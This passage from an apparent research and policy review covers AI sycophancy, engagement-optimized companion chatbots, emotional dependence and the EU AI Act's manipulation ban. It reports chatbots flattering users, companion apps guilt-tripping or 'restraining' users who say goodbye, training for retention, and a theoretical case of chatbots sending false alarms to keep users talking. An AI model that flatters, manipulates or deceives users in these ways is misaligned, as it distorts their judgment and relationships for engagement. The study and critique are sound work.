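The paper's best-known figure, that AI models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is easy to misread. A chart of the advice results labels each model with its difference from the 39% human rate, so the average gap of 48 appears to be in percentage points. That would put the models' average at about 87%, rather than the 58% that a relative increase of 48% would give.

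These rates also exclude most replies. The median model took an explicit side in only 885 of its replies to the requests for advice and 1,432 of its replies about harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues excluded the rest because human annotators could not reliably distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. They also tried counting those replies in various ways and report that models still endorsed users far more than people did.

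The human baseline is more contentious. The 0% for forum posts follows from how the researchers chose them, and strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend would be. Meng, a biologist at Peking University, objected in a letter to *Science* that people are also likely to flatter each other, which the study's baselines may not capture (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's group accepted that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They argued that outsiders with no stake in a conflict are a fair comparison for a system that many users consider neutral, and said that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. This defence is reasonable when someone wants an outside opinion, but weaker when they want comfort.

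### What flattering replies did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of four dilemmas from the forum. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or, like the forum, told them they were wrong. In one of these two experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had written all the replies.

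In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated difference between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

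| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
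| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects, but they were all in the same direction. Participants who received approval felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. One possible reason is that the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

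The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and a chatbot that condemned them would have been as unreliable as one that praised them. The experiments with imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outsiders had at least judged the behaviour.

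Participants did not seem to recognize the flattery. They described the approving chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the stated source, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. People also trusted a reply less when they thought AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The Google DeepMind list includes deception about an AI's identity, and many people would support a duty to disclose that an adviser is an AI, but disclosure did not protect people's judgement here.

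### What "dependence" means in the study

The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to a single question about how likely participants would be to use the AI model for similar questions in the future. Answers were 13% higher after approval in both the tone experiment and the live chat. A chart caption in the preprint calls this "reliance", and the *Science* version calls it "dependence". The experiments did not track whether participants came back.

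This is much weaker than emotional dependence, in which people find it hard to cut down on a system they rely on for support, or let it displace other relationships. People can plan to return to a good dentist without being emotionally dependent on them. A single session would also be unlikely to reveal emotional dependence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers repeated use, including a three-week study, but its findings concern attachment more than advice.

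The argument about incentives, though, does not require evidence of dependence. Participants rated the quality of approving responses 9% to 15% higher, and these ratings closely resemble the user feedback that companies collect. If users gave thumbs-ups in the same way, a model trained on them would learn to take the user's side. The evidence about retention is less direct, because people's plans to use a product poorly predict whether they will.

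The two versions of the paper agree on these points. The preprint had 1,604 participants because it lacked the experiment on the stated source, and it put the overall gap between models and people at 50% instead of 49%. Their results on tone differ. In the preprint, warmth altered the effect of flattery on both moral trust and the likelihood of returning. In the *Science* version, which corrected for testing several outcomes, warmth altered only the effect on moral trust. The *Science* version reports a coefficient of −0.57 for moral trust, the same value the preprint reported for the likelihood of returning, so one version may contain an error.

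### Whether human ratings favour agreement

Well before these experiments, researchers suspected that people's ratings reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and reported that human preference data sometimes favoured agreeable answers over correct ones.

Later work has found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification, so that a model is not penalized for agreeing with someone who is right. For each collection, it took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which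 they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in ratings by paid workers, 8.6 in votes by visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. In all three, the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable.

Much of the preference for agreement arose where users were right, and the researchers conclude that the data do not support the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. These voters were ordinary users judging replies to real prompts, and the subject was close to the one Cheng and colleagues studied. In the five-country collection, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The results therefore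 seem to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what the company asks them to judge. The researchers used a language model to identify invalid claims, and its classifications may be unreliable on moral questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a company could introduce sycophancy without using any human ratings. Developers increasingly have one AI model grade another's replies. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 qualities, the researchers then trained a small Llama model with instructions that emphasized the quality and, separately, with instructions that emphasized its opposite. Inappropriate agreement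 averaged 39.9% when the qualities were emphasized and 36.9% when their opposites were. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

Personal information had a larger effect. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it reported no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. This test used invented users and profiles that closely fitted the questions, so ordinary memory may have less effect, but the result gives companies a reason to check whether memory increases sycophancy.

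### Obvious flattery and quiet agreement

OpenAI's users mocked the April update, so people do not reward every kind of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why they reward some kinds and not others. The researchers had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. They used statistical analysis to group the ratings into three parts, then compared each part with how much people trusted the chatbot and wanted to use it. The table gives the correlations from the two samples used to test the final scale.

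| Part of sycophancy | Example of an item | Correlation with trust | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | showed excessive flattery | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Uncritical agreement | supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Excitement | was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

People disliked chatbots that seemed eager to please and liked enthusiastic ones, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. This may differ from the finding that people prefer a chatbot that approves of them because Rehani's participants were reading other people's conversations, and flattery is easier to recognize when it is directed at someone else. The results are also correlations, so they do not show that making a chatbot more enthusiastic would make people trust it more.

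Readers also rated chatbots that agreed uncritically as more empathetic, which makes warmth and agreement hard to separate. The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied the two independently. A friendlier tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but approval changed both, even when it was written in machine-like language. A company could therefore please its critics by making its chatbot sound less gushing without reducing the harm.

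Approval often comes in language that does not look like flattery. Stanford (2026) reported that the models in the study rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A filter for compliments would mostly catch fawning, which companies already have a commercial reason to remove.

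### Users' reactions to a more candid assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared flattery with an alternative closer to one a company might offer. They used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were told to be sycophantic (one mildly, one strongly), and the fourth was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. In one study, 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one of the versions to improve emails they had written.

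In the discussions, people gave the candid version the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. But it did best in a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The candid version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

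People did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that a company may lose approval by making its assistant more candid but gain little by adding flattery. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions in 72% to 80% of test questions, where an impartial model would average 50%. Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could also have missed a small advantage. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the candid version for disagreeing or for how it worded its disagreement. If the problem was the wording, a company could fix it without giving up accuracy.

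People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Sycophantic versions did not lead to longer conversations, and people's final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The candid version seemed more likely to lower people's confidence, which fell in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. However, the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

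These results limit what one can conclude from Cheng and colleagues' findings without contradicting them. People have less at stake in a discussion of plastic bags than in a quarrel with a sister, and flattery can do little harm in an email to customer service. Some people also value validation for its own sake. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, a few users defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

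### Misleading people with true examples

An assistant can also make people overconfident without praising them or stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it. Others used an ordinary GPT model, which tended to give them examples that fitted their current guess. They grew more confident but found the rule only about a fifth as often.

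An invented case shows why even a careful reasoner would go wrong. A woman thinks a rule is equally likely to be "even numbers up to 100", which is correct, or "multiples of four up to 100", which is her guess. She assumes that the examples she sees are drawn at random from the true rule. There are 50 even numbers and 25 multiples of four, so any particular multiple of four is twice as likely to come up if her guess is right. To be helpful, an assistant shows her 12, 40 and 64, which all fit her guess. Each example doubles the odds in its favour, so they reach 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If the three even numbers had been chosen at random, there would have been a seven in eight chance that at least one refuted her guess.

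Her reasoning is sound and every example is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the examples do not depend on what she believes. The man with the food stall made the same mistake when the recommender showed him only true success stories.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to audit models for sycophancy before release, using measures such as the endorsement rate. Because such an audit would cover thousands of replies, it could detect a model that sides with users too often even if each reply is defensible. Someone would have to decide how often is too often, for example what share of people who plan to open a food stall should be told that it is a good idea.

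## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

The experiments on flattering advice measured its effects within one session, which is too short to show whether people come to depend on the adviser. Companion chatbots are a better place to look for dependence, because their makers sell a lasting relationship. Apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai let people talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. The companies make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so a user who stays longer and returns more often usually earns them more.

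### Training a chatbot to keep conversations going

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai's maker gives an unusually open account of optimizing a chatbot for engagement, so that users would talk to it for longer and come back. The paper calls retention "the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise".

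They started with GPT-J, a language model they had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they inferred ratings from what users did. One label counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing, and another counted it as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The researchers trained a small reward model on records from the app to predict these reactions. For each user message, GPT-J generated four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. GPT-J stayed the same, so the reward model only chose among replies that GPT-J could already produce.

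The researchers compared three reward models with the plain chatbot for 30 days, using separate groups of new users. The table gives the change relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

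These are relative changes, so a 30% rise in retention could mean that 13% of users remained instead of 10%. According to the abstract, conversations also became up to 70% longer, but that figure appears in none of the paper's tables. The version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17%.

Predicting whether users would keep writing increased conversation length the most, but predicting whether they would reject a reply increased retention twice as much. One innocent explanation is that people return to a chatbot that gives fewer bad replies. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among the heaviest users of Zo, an earlier social chatbot, where people with very long sessions tended to have fewer sessions.

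The label for continued conversation counts a friendly goodbye as a failure, because it is usually the last message, and counts a reply that draws a few more messages from a departing user as a success. Meta's training on hearts had the opposite bias and produced a chatbot that said goodbye too often.

Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the winning replies said. The replies may have been funnier, more coherent, more flattering or more clinging. A regulator who read the paper would learn what the company optimized and how much more people used the app, but would find no description of the chatbot's behaviour to compare with a list of forbidden techniques.

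### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and long conversations were more likely to contain one.

They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37%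 is an average that excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

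| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming that leaving would hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
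| Hinting at something the user would miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraining the user, for example by "grabbing" an arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It kept people in the chat about six times as long as a polite goodbye. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times can only refer to the number of messages, which started close to zero. This reply worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so it did not require much of a relationship with the chatbot.

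Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

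These experiments measured how long people stayed after saying goodbye, not whether they came back the next day. The ratings suggest that some tactics could lose customers even if they prolong a conversation, because claims of hurt feelings and attempts to restrain the user made people much more inclined to quit. The hint did not have this effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Commercial pressure may therefore lead companies to drop the crudest tactics but keep the hint, which was the most effective.

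A rule against specific techniques could list all of these tactics. One clause could ban guilt appeals, including the claim that leaving hurts the chatbot, and another could ban withholding information to delay a user who is leaving. Each tactic is visible in a single reply, so an inspector could repeat the test in an afternoon.

The test cannot show where the tactics came from. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many different characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A character written as a jealous vampire may object when a user leaves because its author wrote it that way, whatever the company trained on. Chai had described a training signal that should favour such objections, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that produced any. Chai may have changed its methods in the two years between the studies. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the absence of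 these tactics in Flourish's responses to its focus on wellness, which is plausible but rests on one app.

Irvine and colleagues measured retention, and De Freitas and colleagues examined the replies, but neither study did both. To close this gap, a company would have to vary the training signal and then check both retention and the replies.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

Neither study measured dependence, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that did. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third used text, a third used a neutral voice and a third used a more expressive voice. The researchers also assigned people to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked, which made nine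 groups.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. In the current version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes.

An earlier version, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. But being assigned to voice itself increased usage, to about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Adjusting for usage therefore undoes part of the randomization, because people who use text for six minutes a day may differ from people who use voice for that long.

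The trial did find that longer voluntary use was consistently associated with more loneliness at the end, less contact with other people, and higher scores for dependence and problematic use. Usage averaged 5.3 minutes a day and reached 28 for the heaviest user. Most participants were far from dependent, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

This association does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers did not decide who would use the chatbot heavily. Suppose some participants go through a break-up in the second week, then feel lonelier by the end of the month and spend more evenings talking to the chatbot. The heaviest users would then be the loneliest even if the chatbot had no effect, or had comforted them a little. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that cannot account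 for later events. The problem is greater for dependence, because a person who feels a need for the chatbot will use it more.

The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial compared versions of the same assistant, mostly with light use, and none had the commercial purpose of a companion app, so finding no significant differences doesn't show that design is harmless.

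### Trials that varied warmth or removed the chatbot

A larger trial varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings or sharing personal details. By adding or subtracting it, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned people to versions at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect.

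In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. They never found the warmer versions more helpful.

The results for attachment were different. Over the month, the warmer versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by an average of 6 points and their sense of being understood by 10. The sadness grew from week to week, especially with the warmer versions, while the sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" increasing while "liking" falls, a pattern psychologists have studied in addiction. The 6-point effect is modest and does not amount to addiction, but participants' psychological and social health did not measurably improve.

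Attachment peaked with the moderately warm versions, not the warmest. Subject matter affected reliance, meaning people's wish to discuss problems with the chatbot and act on its advice, more than warmth did. Assigning people to emotional conversations instead of political ones raised reliance by almost 9 points, while the warmer versions raised it by 3. A rule limited to simulated feelings would not address the larger effect of subject matter.

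The results also matter for how companies train chatbots. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour after a month. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help with this problem. Training for retention might not help, because people may still want to use a chatbot after their liking for it has faded.

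In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Among those who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

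The effect is small and comes mostly from practical use. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could not ask ChatGPT. An honest answer about a recipe can therefore replace a call to a relative, even though it uses no flattery, guilt or other technique that a rule might prohibit.

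These findings warrant caution because 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and participants knew what they had given up. Everyone had also agreed in advance to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but no larger for those who used it more each day, so daily minutes may be a poor measure of how much an assistant has taken the place of other people.

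There is also evidence that companions help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without one. But daily messages to a companion reduced loneliness less than daily messages to another person chosen at random, although the two people had already met briefly, which slightly favoured the human.

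These findings are compatible if companions give relief in the moment but do harm when they replace human contact. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes the literature in roughly this way and adds that people with little support from others may be most at risk from heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human contact, but this predictive link, like the association in Fang's trial, does not establish causation.

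### False alarms as a way to raise engagement

A provider that set out to maximize engagement might make its chatbot deceptive as well as warm. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a model from economics to work out when lying would be advantageous for an emotional-support chatbot.

In the model, a user either needs support or is fine. The chatbot has this information, but the user knows only the general odds. The chatbot sends one of two messages, "you need support" or "you are fine", and the user decides whether to keep talking. Users want to talk only if the probability that they need support reaches some threshold. The provider wants them to talk in either case. Before any conversation, the provider chooses how often the chatbot will send each message, and users take that policy into account.

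Suppose that 20 of 100 users need support, and that users keep talking only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. If the chatbot sends no message, nobody keeps talking, because the chance is only 20%. If it honestly tells only the 20 who need support, those 20 keep talking. The provider can increase engagement by having the chatbot also tell 20 of the other 80 that they need support. Half of the 40 people who receive the message do need support, which is just enough to persuade all of them, so engagement doubles from 20% to 40%. One more false message would lower the chance to 20 in 41, and users would stop acting on the message.

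In general, if p is the share of users who need support and x is the threshold, with p below x, then:

- share of users who are fine but receive a false alarm = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − x)/x]
- share of all users who keep talking = p/x

If p is 0.2 and x is 0.5, these are 25% and 40%. More sceptical users get more honest messages. If the threshold were 80%, the provider could send only five false alarms per 100 users, and engagement would fall to 25%.

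| Policy | Users who keep talking | Users who make the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0% | 80% |
| Honest messages | 20% | 100% |
| Selective false alarms | 40% | 80% |
| Telling everyone they need support | 0% | 80% |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies increase engagement without making users worse off on average. This is true only in comparison with a chatbot that sends no messages, which is how the paper models a truthful one. In this example, a right choice is worth 0.5 to a user. The average benefit is 0.4 with either false alarms or no messages and 0.5 with honest messages, so users get a fifth less benefit from the lies than from honesty.

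The result depends heavily on the assumption that users know the provider's policy. If they believed whatever the chatbot told them, the provider could send the alarm to all 100 and keep everyone talking. Real people also have some idea of how they feel, which would make them harder to fool. The paper is a theoretical account of an incentive and offers no evidence that any company behaves this way.

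The false alarms are deception, which technique rules name and which the Google DeepMind list places in its higher-risk group. But they are hard to catch, because an inspector who reads "You seem to be having a hard time" cannot tell whether it is a lie, an honest mistake or a perceptive remark. The inspector would have to find out how a large number of users were doing and discover that the chatbot was wrong about half of those it had called troubled.

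### What one message can reveal

Some warning signs can be recognized from a single message, such as the apps' replies to a goodbye or a chatbot's claim that nobody else understands the user. But dependence is a condition of the user, so it can't be identified from the chatbot's behavior alone. A user may receive a manipulative message without becoming dependent, or become dependent after thousands of harmless ones.

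Emotional dependence can also go unnoticed while the chatbot is available. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A reviewer who read the chatbot's replies from the first three weeks would have had little reason to expect this.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with work, study or planning and gradually began discussing personal problems. One had not noticed the change until wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety tests that score one reply at a time miss this gradual shift. The study shows how reliance can develop, but it can't show how often this happens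 because the sample was small and included only existing users.

Several of these people had turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a therapist or did not want to burden their friends, and they valued the help. Some would otherwise have had no support, so heavy use alone is poor evidence of harm.

Identifying dependence requires following the same people over time. A company's records can show that someone's use is rising, or that they keep returning soon after saying goodbye, but someone has to ask users whether they have stopped seeing friends. To attribute the change to the product, researchers also need a comparison group, such as people with a less warm version or people who have stopped using the chatbot for a while. A rule aimed at dependence itself, like China's for companion services, has to rely on this slower evidence, most of which only the companies can collect.

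## Laws that ban named techniques: the EU AI Act and Washington State

The European Union's AI Act bans broad kinds of manipulative technique and protects everyone, but only against serious harm. Washington State's law on companion chatbots lists eight techniques, including excessive praise, and requires no proof of serious harm, but the list protects only minors. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a test case for both laws.

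### The elements of the European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, almost three months before the GPT-4o update. It covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market as well as those that use one. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, an authority has to show that:

- the system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques;
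- the technique had the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- this led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision caused somebody significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think-tank commentary, the European Parliament's amendments led to the wider final text, which also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques and unintended effects.

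The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) provide definitions and examples. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were also still a draft when the GPT-4o update appeared. Under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), they would apply only after formal adoption, and the later version is dated 29 July 2025.

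In the February text, a subliminal technique influences people without their noticing, for example through images flashed too briefly to register. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or "objectively" aims to do so, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Persuasion remains legal if its aims are open and its information is accurate.

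The European Commission takes its test for distortion from consumer law, under which an authority only has to show that a practice was capable of changing people's decisions. The authority would normally consider the average member of the affected group. It may consider particular individuals instead if the manipulation is personalised or mainly harms vulnerable people.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission adds that psychological harm may build up over time without being immediately apparent, so the ban can also cover the combined effect of many messages.

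Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. In one, which illustrates the psychological harm the ban addresses, human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent on the app, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. In the other, human-like design makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency", and the ban does not apply. Engagement optimization is therefore not illegal in itself. The two apps' replies might be much alike, so an inspector would have to find out what had happened to the users.

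### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Commission considers that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude behaviour that a model has picked up in training. A system may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, or because "reinforcement learning from human feedback can be 'gamed' through manipulative techniques". In this passage, the Commission cites a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on how such training can go wrong. It takes the same view of deception that a system learns because deception improves its performance.

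The Commission would not treat "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour as purposefully manipulative, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It does not define "incidental", although how far the ban covers engagement-trained systems depends on that word.

It makes more sense to call behaviour incidental when it happens now and then, like the occasional false statements the Commission would excuse in chatbots, than when training has repeatedly rewarded it. On this reading, flattery learned from users' ratings falls within the ban. OpenAI could argue that the flattery was incidental because it was a by-product of trying to make the model more helpful. But gaming of human feedback is nearly always such a by-product, so the argument would exempt most of what the Commission's own example covers. Even on OpenAI's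 reading, the exception protects only companies that took precautions, so what a company tested before launch becomes legal evidence.

A court might reject the Commission's view. In Article 5(1)(a), "purposefully" describes the technique, while "effect" describes the distortion of behaviour. A company could therefore argue that the ban covers techniques that somebody chose, even if their effects were unforeseen, but not techniques that nobody chose. The Commission could reply that the Act recognises that an AI system can have implicit objectives that nobody programmed. But the company could cite the Commission's statement that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

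Most of the commentary accepts that the ban does not depend on human intent, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the draft guidelines this way. *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, from the law firm Freshfields, calls the Commission's interpretation of the prohibited practices "notably broad" but warns that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum agrees about intent but considers the threshold for a breach high and parts of the test highly subjective.

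*Manipulation and the AI Act* describes the ban as narrower than it is. It summarises the article as covering techniques with the objective of distorting behaviour, and omits those that do so unintentionally. It also points out that the Act does not class chatbots as high-risk, so a chatbot that escapes the ban faces little more than transparency duties. The second point is more serious, because it means that regulating chatbots depends heavily on a ban whose violation is hard to prove.

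### The GPT-4o update as a legal test

No authority is known to have brought a case over the update, and the strength of any case would depend heavily on which replies it concerned. The table gives a rough assessment of four replies, assuming a court accepts the Commission's reading. The food stall and the quarrel between brothers are invented examples.

| Reply | Prohibited technique | Impaired decision | Significant harm |
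|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a joking user that a "soggy cereal cafe" has potential | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Praising the plan for the food stall | Arguable | Plausible | Possible, if the man loses his savings |
| Encouraging an angry man to confront his brother tonight | Arguable | Plausible | Depends on what he does |
| Celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user with an eating disorder | Strong | Strong | Strong |

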